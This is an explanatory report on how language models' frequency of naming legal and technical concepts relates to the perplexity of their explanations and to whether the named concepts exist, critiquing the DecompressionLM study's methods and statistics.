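# How Often a Language Model Names a Concept, How Confidently It Explains It, and What This Says About Rare Facts

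## What do frequency, perplexity and confidence mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to make these estimates by training on a very large body of writing, which covers some subjects much more than others. In American law, for example, *res judicata*, the rule that a party cannot sue again over a claim that a court has finally decided, comes up in every course on civil procedure. Few people outside tort law have heard of the last clear chance doctrine, which lets a careless accident victim recover damages if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. Most US states have replaced it with rules that divide damages by fault.

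*DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) drew 8,192 short lists of American bar exam concepts from Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The doctrine of *res judicata* appeared 361 times and that of last clear chance 4 times. Such counts are easy to get, and so are the probabilities that a model assigns to its own explanation of each doctrine. Whether either number indicates how far to trust the explanation depends on several quantities that are called "frequency" or "confidence" but can differ from one another.

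### Tokens and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. To build the vocabulary, software starts with single characters and keeps adding the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023, *Language Models*). A Latin name such as *res judicata* is therefore likely to take several tokens, while "court" takes one.

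At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probabilities add up to one, and none is exactly zero. After the words "the doctrine of res", a model trained on plenty of legal text would probably give most of the probability to the first tokens of "judicata" and "ipsa" (as in *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule about inferring negligence), and very little to all other tokens.

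Software then chooses a token. It can take the most probable one every time, which yields the same text on every run, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that it picks a token with probability 0.6 about six times in ten. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the calculation repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, one request produces many different lists of legal concepts. Over enough lists, the count of a concept reflects how probable a mention of it is under that request. The count depends on the model, the wording of the request and the sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, which change the odds before each draw. Small counts are also unreliable, since a doctrine that appears four times in one batch of lists could easily appear two or seven times in the next.

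### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the probabilities of a whole passage into one number. For a passage of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ that follows a prompt $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

In words: take the probability that the model gave to each token in the passage, take its negative logarithm, average over the passage, and undo the logarithm with the exponential. Suppose that an explanation of *res judicata* contains the words "bars a second suit", and that the model gives these four tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average is 0.602, and the exponential of 0.602 is about 1.83. (A shortcut gives the same result: the four probabilities multiply to 0.09, and the fourth root of 1/0.09 is 1.83.)

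Serrano and colleagues suggest reading the figure as a branching factor. On average, the uncertainty at each step was the same as in choosing among 1.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token in the passage has a probability of 1.

A single improbable token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short passage. If the 0.25 drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises from 1.83 to 4.08. The effect is much smaller in a long passage. A hundred tokens at 0.6 each have a perplexity of 1.67, and if one of them drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.74. That one token could be a wrong year in an otherwise routine paragraph. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this for a common type of language model and the task of copying strings of bits. If such a model copies one endless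 string with certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly, even though its perplexity on the correct copy approaches 1 as the strings get longer.

### Scoring human text and scoring the model's own

Researchers normally compute perplexity on text that people wrote and that was not in the model's training data, which gives them an outside standard. A model whose training data contained nothing about last clear chance would predict a treatise on the subject poorly, so low perplexity on that treatise carries some information about content. Veličković and colleagues point out that even then, perplexity mixes correctness with confidence, and a less accurate model can score better than a more accurate one if its confidence fits its accuracy better.

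Self-scored perplexity has no outside standard, because the model that writes the explanation also supplies the probabilities used to score it. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudumbai and Bell, 2024) shows that, for a long text sampled from a model, the logarithm of the perplexity approaches the average entropy of the distributions from which the tokens came. Entropy is near zero when one token holds almost all the probability and large when many tokens share it. A low self-scored perplexity therefore means that, at most steps, only a few tokens were likely, not that the explanation is correct.

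A fluent explanation can therefore be wrong. The older and better-known rule of contributory negligence barred careless victims from recovering anything. A model could write that last clear chance "bars recovery by a negligent plaintiff". This is stock legal phrasing, and every token would be highly probable, but it states the reverse of the doctrine. The correct sentence is less predictable and might well score worse.

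Perplexity is also hard to compare between explanations of two doctrines. Mudumbai and Bell note that the theory justifies using perplexity to compare several models on one text, but not to compare different texts under one model. They were writing about detecting machine-written text, where the question is which text fits the model, but their caution seems to apply here too. An explanation of *res judicata* may have lower perplexity because the topic tends to be explained in set phrases, and one of last clear chance may have higher perplexity because it mentions *Davies v. Mann*, the 1842 English case about a donkey on the highway. These differences may have nothing to do with accuracy.

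### Training frequency, output frequency and popularity

Training frequency is how often a concept or fact appears in a model's training text. Output frequency is how often a concept appears across many independent answers to the same open request, like the 361 and the 4 above. Popularity is a public stand-in for training frequency, usually a Wikipedia page's view count or the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts.

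Researchers use the stand-in because most companies keep their training text private. Even when the text is public, counting is laborious because someone has to decide which strings refer to the concept. American lawyers also call *res judicata* "claim preclusion", so a search for the Latin alone would miss those passages. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion training tokens for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Before counting, they used another model to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States.

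Correlation measures how well popularity serves its purpose. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear tendency. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of raw values.

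Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, including people, places and products, and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type. Across both groups combined, the Spearman correlation between training frequency and Wikipedia page views averaged 0.76. This is high partly because of the design, since almost any sensible measure will rank very common entities above very rare ones. Among the rarest entities alone, the average fell to 0.10, and for people and places it was almost zero. A narrow range of counts tends to lower a correlation, but it probably explains only part of this drop, because OLMo's judgments of which of two of the same rare entities was more popular correlated with training frequency at about 0.28 for the smaller model tested and 0.31 for the larger.

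Other comparisons of popularity and frequency give widely varying correlations. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.81 for 525 concepts in the Pile, a public training corpus. The count of 49 for "Dark Souls (video game)", one of its least popular examples, is probably low because people seldom type the title with its Wikipedia-style bracket. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) covers a far larger set of Wikidata entities and reports an r of only 0.29 between the logarithms of their counts in Wikidata and in Dolma, an open training corpus, which is about 8 per cent of shared variation. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles correlate at 0.34. Popularity is therefore good enough to distinguish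 *res judicata* from an obscure doctrine, but it is a poor guide to which of two obscure doctrines appears more often in the training text.

### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

"Confidence" is an equally loose term. One definition, used in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which equals one divided by the perplexity. For the four-token example above, this is 1/1.83, or about 0.55.

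Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. The model generates a figure like "90%" as text, just like the rest of its answer, and the figure doesn't have to match the token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also treats verbal hedges, such as "probably", as a separate signal.

Agreement is the share of matching answers when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model answers 20 times whether last clear chance helps the plaintiff or the defendant, and 14 answers favour the plaintiff, agreement is 14/20, or 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives a practical reason to use this method, which is that commercial services may not reveal token probabilities. For a one-token answer, agreement under plain sampling is an estimate of the token probability.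 For longer answers, the two measures can differ because a model may split its probability between wordings such as "res judicata" and "claim preclusion". Each wording then has a lower probability, although a person comparing the answers would see that they all name the same rule.

Agreement and output frequency are both counts over repeated answers, but agreement concerns a question with a right answer, on which the answers can conflict. A request to list legal concepts has thousands of acceptable responses, and a list that omits last clear chance does not contradict one that includes it. The doctrine's 4 appearances are therefore not evidence that the model is uncertain about what the doctrine holds.

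Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held fixed the answers of five open models to questions from four datasets and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by score changed as well, so no rescaling would make the two sets of scores agree. The wording of the instruction caused most of the shift in how token scores compared with stated confidence. Self-scored perplexity is open to the same effect, so it means little without the prompt used.

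### The claim and the links it needs

This report examines the claim that a model has lower self-scored perplexity when explaining the concepts it lists more often. Hong and You describe this as "higher confidence", meaning that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in its explanation. Their correlations range from −0.16 to −0.38, excluding a compressed version of the model whose output had broken down. Output frequency therefore accounts for roughly 3 to 14 per cent of the variation in perplexity.

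As it stands, the claim relates two properties of a model's output to each other. Before it said anything about truth, it would need further links:

- Output frequency would have to follow training frequency. *Res judicata* would have to come up often because the training text mentions it often, and not because of the wording of the request, the sampling settings or later training in how to answer users.
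- Training frequency would have to bring knowledge. A doctrine's name can appear thousands of times in lists of exam topics without a word about what the doctrine holds.
- Confidence would have to go with correctness, so that explanations made of more probable tokens are true more often. Researchers call the match between confidence and the share of correct answers calibration, and a good match on familiar doctrines does not guarantee one on last clear chance.

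## What did the study that reported the relation measure?

Hong and You built DecompressionLM to find out how compressing a language model changes the range of concepts it can list. The relation between output frequency and perplexity was a by-product. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they report it in one sentence of the results section, next to a table of correlations.

All the correlations come from one model, Meta's openly downloadable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hong and You tested five variants of it. The baseline, BF16, stores each of the model's roughly eight billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 16 bits. The other four are compressed to save memory and use either 8 bits per weight (GPTQ-Int8) or 4 bits (AWQ-4bit, BNB-4bit and GPTQ-Int4).

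### From a request to a correlation

For each variant, Hong and You followed the same steps in four fields: US law, the version-control software Git, radiology, and US aviation rules.

1. They gave the model a short request. The one for law opens "Generate United States bar exam legal concepts as keywords" and goes on to ask for one concept per line, in English, with no explanations, starting from a random concept.
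2. They collected 8,192 answers, each at most 16 tokens long. Every answer started afresh from the request, so no answer could affect another.
3. They split the answers into lines, tidied the lines into names, merged names with almost the same spelling, and counted how often each name came up.
4. They picked 200 of the names.
5. They had the same variant write a short explanation of each, in the style of a Wikipedia article.
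6. They computed the perplexity of each explanation under the variant that had written it, and then the correlation between the counts and the perplexities.

Sixteen tokens leave room for perhaps three to five legal terms, so output frequency in this study is how often a concept appears among the first few items of a list. A doctrine that Llama would reliably put fortieth in a longer list would have a count near zero.

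The cut-off also makes long names less likely to be counted, because the software discards the last line of an answer if it is unfinished. A two-token name followed by a line break fits if it starts within the first 14 positions, but a seven-token name has to start within the first nine. This probably explains some of the difference in count between "hearsay" and a name like "consideration in contract formation".

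The merging of similar names is another weak point. The software scores the similarity of two names by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and it merges names that score at least 90 out of 100. Hong and You printed a sample of the counts for Mistral-Nemo, another model they ran through the listing steps. In that sample, "hearsay" has a count of 178, and "1. hearsay", with a list number still attached, is a separate concept with a count of 71. "Contractformation" and "1. contract formation" are also separate, with counts of 204 and 30. "Due process" appears as "due proces" because the software evidently strips a final "s" to make plurals singular.

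When Hong and You raised the merging threshold from 85 to 95, the number of legal concepts for the uncompressed Llama rose only from 5,212 to 5,259. They count this as a sign of robustness, and the total is robust. But the small change also means that very few pairs of names fall between those two values. Duplicates like "1. hearsay" fall below the threshold at every setting tried, so they are not merged. A common concept can therefore lose part of its count to a variant spelling, and the variant can enter the sample of 200 as a separate, rare concept.

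### How the software chose the answers

Hong and You used arithmetic decoding, in which one number between 0 and 1, called a code, determines the whole answer, whereas ordinary sampling draws a new random number for every token. Suppose a model starts its list with "negligence" with probability 0.4, "hearsay" with probability 0.35 and "res" with probability 0.25. The software gives these words the ranges 0 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. The code 0.8 is in the range for "res", so the answer starts with "res". The software then divides that range in the same way. If "judicata" has probability 0.8 after "res" and "ipsa" has 0.2, then "judicata" gets 0.75 to 0.95 and "ipsa" gets 0.95 to 1. The code 0.8 therefore gives "res judicata", and the software repeats this process until the answer ends.

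The codes come from the Van der Corput sequence, which begins 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. Each new code lands in one of the widest gaps left by the earlier ones. A number's code is its binary digits, reversed and placed after the point, so six, which is 110 in binary, becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In the example, the first 16 codes produce "res judicata" four times and "res ipsa" not at all, and the first 32 produce "res ipsa" once. *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, by Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, says such schemes are attractive because they generate many varied answers in parallel, and that older methods lack either the parallelism or the variety.

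For common concepts, this makes the counts steadier. Since 8,192 is a power of two, the codes form an even grid with steps of 1/8,192. An opening line with probability 0.01 gets 81 or 82 codes, whereas under ordinary sampling its count could easily range from 64 to 100.

Rare concepts gain much less. An opening line with probability 1/80,000 takes up a stretch about a tenth as wide as the gap between codes, so it has about a one in ten chance of containing a code. There are a great many such lines, and those that do contain a code get a count of 1, the same as a line ten times as probable. Concepts with a count of 1 can therefore have very different probabilities.

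Rerunning the same codes would not expose this, because they give the same answers. Hong and You therefore shifted the whole sequence to eight random starting points, with 2,048 answers each. In law, two runs of the uncompressed Llama shared on average only 18.5 per cent of their combined concepts. Each run yielded about 1,840 concepts, of which 268 appeared in all eight. Which rare concepts enter the experiment thus depends largely on the random starting point. Plain random sampling would have the same problem. On the smaller list of another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the grid found about 164 concepts and ordinary sampling about 155, and Hong and You do not claim that their scheme always covers more.

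### The correlations

A negative correlation means that concepts with higher counts had explanations with lower perplexity.

| Variant | US law | Git | Radiology | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (uncompressed) | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| GPTQ-Int8 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| AWQ-4bit | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| BNB-4bit | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| GPTQ-Int4 (collapsed) | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

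The GPTQ-Int4 row can be set aside because compression damaged this variant too badly for its near-zero correlation to show how a working model behaves. Its explanations had a median perplexity of around 10,000, and in law it shared only 4 of its 1,502 concepts with the uncompressed model.

All 16 correlations in the other four rows are negative but small, so output frequency accounts for only about 3 to 14 per cent of the variation in perplexity.

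With 200 concepts, there is also a good deal of uncertainty in each figure. The usual way to get a 95 per cent interval is to transform the correlation so that its sampling error is roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform back. For the uncompressed model in law, with $r = -0.17$ and $n = 200$,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = -0.172, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = 0.071$$

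The interval for $z$ runs from −0.311 to −0.032, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.30 to −0.03. The law data therefore fit both a modest relation and practically none. The evidence for a relation is stronger in aviation, where the same calculation for the correlation of −0.38 gives an interval from about −0.49 to −0.25.

The results in the table agree across four quite different fields, which makes pure chance an unlikely explanation. The 16 figures are not 16 separate confirmations, though, because the four working variants are copies of one model with nearly the same weights. Whatever quirk produces a correlation in one is likely to recur in the others.

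The differences in perplexity are also small. Mean perplexity ranges from 2.34 to 3.05 across the working variants. For the uncompressed model in law, the mean is 2.51 and the standard deviation is 0.44. With a correlation of −0.17, a concept whose count is one standard deviation above average has a predicted perplexity about 0.07 lower (0.17 × 0.44), which is 2.44 instead of 2.51. In aviation, the same increase in count predicts a perplexity about 0.25 lower. The gap between fields is larger than either of these differences, since the uncompressed model averages 2.36 on radiology and 2.98 on aviation. Few people would conclude from this gap that Llama knows radiology better.

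Hong and You put little emphasis on the relation. They read the narrow range of perplexities as a sign that listing a concept and explaining it are partly separate abilities, and they write that a model "may generate equally fluent explanations for frequent and rare concepts". For example, a model might hardly ever list last clear chance, yet explain it smoothly once a user had named it. Immediately after the quoted passage, they report higher confidence for frequent concepts. The two statements are compatible only because the difference in confidence is small.

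They write that perplexity stays in a narrow range across the variants even where the number of concepts collapses, and they give GPTQ-Int4 as an example of a collapse. But in their table, GPTQ-Int4 is the variant with perplexities in the tens of thousands.

### Which text did Hong and You score?

In the first version, Hong and You say that the model wrote explanations and that the same model scored them. They contradict this in an appendix to a later version, where they say they computed perplexity on "the extraction prompt itself" and left out the model's response. They add that the result is "not an explanation-level or continuation-level measure". Yet the caption of the perplexity table in that version still refers to explaining concepts. They also say the appendix gives the exact prompts for each experiment, but every prompt listed there is a request for concepts rather than explanations.

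The text whose perplexity was measured cannot literally be "the extraction prompt", despite what the appendix says. That prompt is the request to list legal concepts, which is the same whichever concept is under study. Its perplexity would be a single number for each variant and field, so there would be no correlation to compute. But the standard deviations of perplexity in the table are between 0.39 and 0.67 for the working variants.

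Perhaps Hong and You scored the prompts that asked for the explanations. Those prompts would have differed only in the name of the concept. Suppose each prompt has 12 tokens besides the name, and these add 12 to the sum of negative log probabilities. Suppose also that the three tokens of "res judicata" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 1, and those of "last clear chance" have probabilities of 0.0002, 0.05 and 0.9. The prompt about "res judicata" then has a perplexity of 3.6 and the one about "last clear chance" has a perplexity of 4.8, before the model has explained either concept.

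A negative correlation would then be almost inevitable, because both measures would depend on how probable the concept's name is. The count reflects its probability after a request to list concepts, and the perplexity of the prompt would reflect its probability after a request to explain something. The correlation would be evidence about how predictable names are, not about whether the model explains familiar concepts more confidently.

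The first version's account seems more likely to be right for the table. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "explanation-level perplexity", and the caption attributes the huge values of GPTQ-Int4 to "a degenerate decoding regime" (decoding means generating text). Values between 2.3 and 3.1 are also ordinary for text that a model has generated itself, but they look low for a short instruction written by a person, because the model has little context for predicting the first words and cannot predict which concept comes next.

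The appendix may describe another calculation, such as one perplexity per variant to compare the compressed models, or it may be a mistake. The abstract links to a public code repository. A scoring script there that reproduces the table, or a correction to the paper, would show how the table's values were calculated. Until then, the claim that models explain often-listed concepts more confidently depends on accepting the first version's description over the later one.

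### Could the correlation come from the measurement?

Even if Hong and You did score the explanations, familiarity with the concept is only one possible cause of a negative correlation. Others are how they counted, what they counted, and the wording of the explanations.

**Skewed counts.** Hong and You used Pearson's correlation, which is strongly affected by extreme values, and the counts are extremely uneven. In the printed sample for Mistral-Nemo, they range from 204 to 1, and every concept in the bottom quarter has a count of 1. Llama's counts are probably at least as uneven. The number of distinct legal concepts from the uncompressed model rose from 1,855 after 2,048 answers to 3,084 after 4,096 and 5,259 after 8,192. A rise this steep is possible only if most of the concepts came up just once. Under the usual assumptions about random sampling, the last doubling implies that about three-quarters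 of them did.

For example, if 150 of the 200 concepts had a count of 1, 40 had a count of 5, and ten had a count of 150, the ten common concepts would account for about 95 per cent of the variation in counts. The correlation would in effect be a comparison of those ten with the rest. An $r$ of −0.17 would mean that their explanations had a perplexity about 0.34 lower on average than the others, which is most of a standard deviation. So there can be a fair-sized difference between the most common concepts and the others even when the correlation is weak. But the correlation would depend very little on differences among the rare concepts, and a few odd explanations of common ones could shift it considerably. The 95 per cent interval calculated above is also less reliable with data like these.

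Hong and You report only Pearson correlations. A correlation based on ranks or on the logarithms of the counts would depend much less on a handful of names, as would a comparison of average perplexity for concepts with counts of 1, 2 to 10, and more than 10. Even in a rank correlation, though, the many concepts that came up once would be tied.

Many of the rare names on the list are not legal concepts. When asked for legal concepts, Mistral-Nemo produced "escolar.py", "2.hair setting" and "sure, here's a random start" once each. If Llama's rare names include similar fragments, and if it explains them in less predictable words, the correlation would partly reflect the difference between legal concepts and nonsense. Such names could also weaken the correlation, because a model might explain some of them in stock phrases. "Mysqli connect errno", also on the list, is a real PHP function that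 a model could well describe this way.

Debris probably cannot account for the whole result in law, though it may account for part of it. If it accounted for all of it, the correlation between count and perplexity would equal the correlation between count and being debris multiplied by the correlation between being debris and perplexity. Hong and You's check of 200 of Llama's legal names against court records gives a rough value for the first of these, since count and presence in the records correlated at 0.23. To produce the observed correlation of −0.17 between count and perplexity, absence from the records would have to correlate with perplexity at about 0.75, which is implausibly high for explanations whose perplexities vary so little. For the compressed variants, where the observed correlation is −0.24, the required correlation would be above 1, which is impossible, assuming that their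 counts relate to the records as the uncompressed model's do. This is not a proof, because the figures come from different samples and absence from the records is only a rough sign of debris.

Models generally give rare words lower probabilities. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures this with grammatical sentences built from more or less common words. In every base model tested (one not trained to answer users), the log probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, by an average of 2.58 points from the most common group to the rarest. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for single tokens in LLaDA, a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's average confidence was 0.68 for tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times in a fine-tuning dataset and 0.88 for those that occurred more than 100,000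 times.

How far this applies to Hong and You's experiment again depends on which text they scored. In a prompt, the rare name has not appeared before, so the model gives its tokens low probability. In an explanation, the model can copy the name from the request, so the name should have little effect on the score. The remaining effect would come from the vocabulary that accompanies an obscure concept, such as the case name *Davies v. Mann* in an explanation of last clear chance.

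A single unusual word, such as a surname, could raise an explanation's perplexity by roughly the difference that the correlation in law predicts between concepts one standard deviation apart in count. In a 100-token explanation with a perplexity of 2.51, replacing one near-certain token with one of probability 0.05 raises the perplexity to about 2.59. Comparing concepts with names of similar length and similarly common words would show how much of the correlation remains, but the table doesn't include this comparison.

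Text that repeats itself is easier to predict. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) compared rules for generating text and found that the rule with the lower perplexity also produced more repeated four-token sequences, so the comparison had to be rerun with the share of repeated sequences held constant. If Llama's explanations of common concepts repeat the same phrases ("the doctrine of *res judicata* provides that", "under the doctrine of *res judicata*"), they will have lower perplexity for that reason, whatever they contain. Hong and You's table does not adjust for repetition or for the length of the explanations. Length could matter because the first tokens of a text, which have the least context, weigh more heavily in a short explanation.

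A predictable passage is not necessarily one that the model remembers. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) searches the training data for highly predictable stretches of generated text. Some had no exact match, and around 20 per cent matched so few documents that a person could review them by hand. A low perplexity for *res judicata* could thus come from a remembered textbook passage or from general legal phrasing that would suit many other doctrines equally well.

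Random error in perplexity or in the counts pulls the correlation towards zero, so it could hide a real relation rather than create a false one. The sample size suggests that the model wrote only one explanation per concept. If so, part of the variation in perplexity is random, because another explanation of the same concept might open differently and score higher or lower. If half the variation in perplexity and a fifth of the variation in counts were random, an underlying correlation of −0.27 would show up as −0.17. Averaging several explanations per concept would reduce this error.

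The sample also excludes every concept that Llama did not list, since each of the 200 names needed a count of at least 1. The experiment therefore compares concepts that come up often with concepts that come up occasionally. It misses many of the rarest doctrines and all the particular facts about them that no list of keywords would include.

### One model

Hong and You also ran the listing steps on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their perplexity table covers only Llama. This may be partly because Qwen produced far fewer distinct names. Its uncompressed form produced only 110 for Git, so there would not have been 200 to explain. In law it produced 384, which would have been enough.

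Testing only one model matters because models differ in the things that could produce the correlation. Qwen listed 384 legal concepts, while the uncompressed Llama listed 5,259 from the same number of answers. Qwen's counts are therefore spread over far fewer names, and there may be much less junk among its rarest ones. A model whose explanations are longer or more formulaic could show a stronger relation or none. The wording of the prompt could also matter, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiment.

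Extending the study to other models would take little work. For their check against court records, Hong and You had already collected 8,192 answers in law from each of 21 models, with the same request and the same limit of 16 tokens. Those answers provide the counts, so only the explanations and their scores are missing.

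## Are the concepts a model names often more likely to be real?

Hong and You also checked whether the legal concepts that models list exist. They took lists from 21 openly downloadable models with up to 16 billion parameters (weights) and picked about 200 names per model, except for one model with about 80. They searched for each name in CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, and counted it as verified if at least one document matched. They called the rest hallucinations, which here means only that the search found nothing.

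Across the 21 rates in their table, the median share of names with no match is 27.8 per cent, and the mean is 28.4. The rates run from 12.1 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B to 56.8 per cent for Llama-3-Smaug-8B. The five models that rank highest on a multiple-choice law test average 15.3 per cent, and the five that rank lowest average 34.9.

These figures compare models with one another. To see whether frequency matters within a model, Hong and You correlated the number of times each name came up with whether it was verified (1 if it was, 0 if not). The correlation is positive in 19 models, ranging from 0.086 to 0.294, and negative in two, at −0.088 and −0.144. So in most models, names that came up more often were more likely to be verified.

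### Why the correlations look weaker than the relation is

A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot come close to 1 when the counts are very uneven. The formula for this case is

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the mean counts of the verified and unverified names, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the counts, and $p$ is the share verified. An appendix to the paper prints the whole sample for Mistral-Nemo, so anyone can work this out. The 159 verified names have a mean count of 20.2 and the 38 unverified ones a mean of 1.7. The standard deviation is 35.7, because a few names have counts near 200. The formula gives 0.20, in line with the published 0.204.

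The correlation would be only 0.21 even if all 38 unverified names had come up just once, so the observed figure is almost as high as it could be with these counts and this many unverified names. Squaring it and saying that frequency "explains 4 per cent" of verification would badly understate the relation.

The share of names verified at each frequency is easier to interpret. Hong and You do not report it, but their appendix marks every name in the Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo samples as verified or not. The figures below come from counting those marks within each of the appendix's frequency bands.

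| Band | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by count | 48 of 49 (98%) | 48 of 49 (98%) |
| Middle half | 89 of 100 (89%) | 80 of 98 (82%) |
| Bottom quarter | 38 of 50 (76%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Even in Gemma's bottom band, where every name came up once in 8,192 answers, three-quarters of the names have a match, so a low count is weak evidence that a name is invented.

The lower two bands overlap, because 55 of the names in Mistral-Nemo's middle band also came up only once. When its names are sorted by actual count, 49 of the 50 that came up at least 22 times were verified (98 per cent), as were 38 of the 42 that came up twice (90 per cent) and 72 of the 105 that came up once (69 per cent).

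No name in the Mistral-Nemo sample has a count between 3 and 21. Hong and You write that they sampled uniformly, but a uniform sample from a list like this would include many names in that range and far fewer very common ones. They seem to have sampled common and rare names separately. If so, the overall share of unverified names in the sample can't be used as an estimate for the model's full list, which probably has a larger proportion of rare names and therefore of unverified ones.

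### What counts as a match

Requiring only one matching document is a weak test. CourtListener holds over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts, according to *Legal Data Resources*, a page by Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. Almost any English word appears somewhere in that much text. "Proton" and "miracle", both from Mistral-Nemo's list of legal concepts, were verified. So was "ship bottom", the name of a borough in New Jersey.

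Some real concepts had no match because the software had stripped their final "s", which left "kantian ethic", "cost benefit analysi" and "legal analysi" on Gemma's list.

The search rules probably explain why. Free Law Project's *Advanced Search and Query Techniques* states that a search for several words normally returns documents containing all of them, while a phrase in quotation marks has to match exactly, including the form of each word. Hong and You do not say whether they used quotation marks. The failures suggest that they did, because "torts duty of care" had no match even though a great many decisions must contain all of those words.

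Exact matching would also account for some odd results in Mistral-Nemo's sample. "Due proces" and "emotional distres" passed, presumably because the same typing or scanning errors appear somewhere in nine million decisions. "Willful blindnes" failed, perhaps because courts use that phrase less and have had fewer chances to misspell it. List numbers that the software failed to remove had a similar effect. "1. choice of law" and "1. qualified immunity" passed, and judges do use such headings, but "2. testamentary freedom" failed.

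The most frequent item in Gemma's sample, "statue of limitation", is a misspelling, and it passed too. The merging step would have combined it with the correct spelling, which differs by one letter, and may have kept the wrong one as the label. The high count therefore doesn't mean that Gemma usually misspells the term.

These errors affect the correlation as well as the totals. A damaged name is more likely to pass if courts discuss the concept often, so the check partly measures how common a phrase is in case law. Variant spellings that the software failed to merge also tend to have low counts and little chance of an exact match, which links rarity to failure even when the concepts are real.

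A recount of Mistral-Nemo's sample shows roughly how large the problem is. Of its 38 failures, 14 are familiar legal terms with a list number, a stray symbol or a missing "s", such as "2. actus reu" and "commingling of asset". At least four of the names that passed do not belong on a list of legal concepts: "proton", "miracle", "ship bottom" and "1.naeus". Another reader might classify a few names differently, but correcting these 18 gives the following results.

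| Times named by Mistral-Nemo | Verified by the search | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 22 or more | 49 of 50 (98%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Twice | 38 of 42 (90%) | 37 of 42 (88%) |
| Once | 72 of 105 (69%) | 82 of 105 (78%) |

Names that came up very often are still more reliable than those that came up once. The difference between names that came up once and those that came up twice shrinks from 22 percentage points to 10, and chance could easily produce a difference that small in samples of this size.

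Checks on academic references have gone wrong in the same way, with much larger errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier audit, which had reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. Most of these failures arose because the audit's software garbled identifiers while extracting text from PDF files. İlter instead read the references from the papers' source files and found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14 per cent) were fabricated.

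### Tail collapse and head corruption

Hong and You distinguish two ways in which models fail the check. In "tail collapse", a model's common names are still reliable, but its rare ones are disproportionately unverified. Their examples are two small models, Granite-3.1-3B (44.7 per cent unverified, correlation +0.153) and EXAONE-3.5-2.4B (46.7 per cent, +0.089). In "head corruption", even the common names are unreliable. They apply this label to the two models with negative correlations, Llama-3-8B (33.2 per cent unverified) and Llama-3-Smaug-8B (56.8 per cent). They attribute tail collapse to small size, and suggest that heavy fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or merging models can cause head corruption.

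The frequency bands above are consistent with at least a mild form of tail collapse, but the correlation for EXAONE is too small to rule out chance. With about 200 names, its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.23.

The evidence for head corruption is weaker. The interval for Llama-3-8B also includes zero, and the one for Smaug only just excludes it. Smaug is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, so the two are not independent examples. Smaug's fine-tuning also cannot explain a negative correlation in Llama-3-8B, which did not have that extra training.

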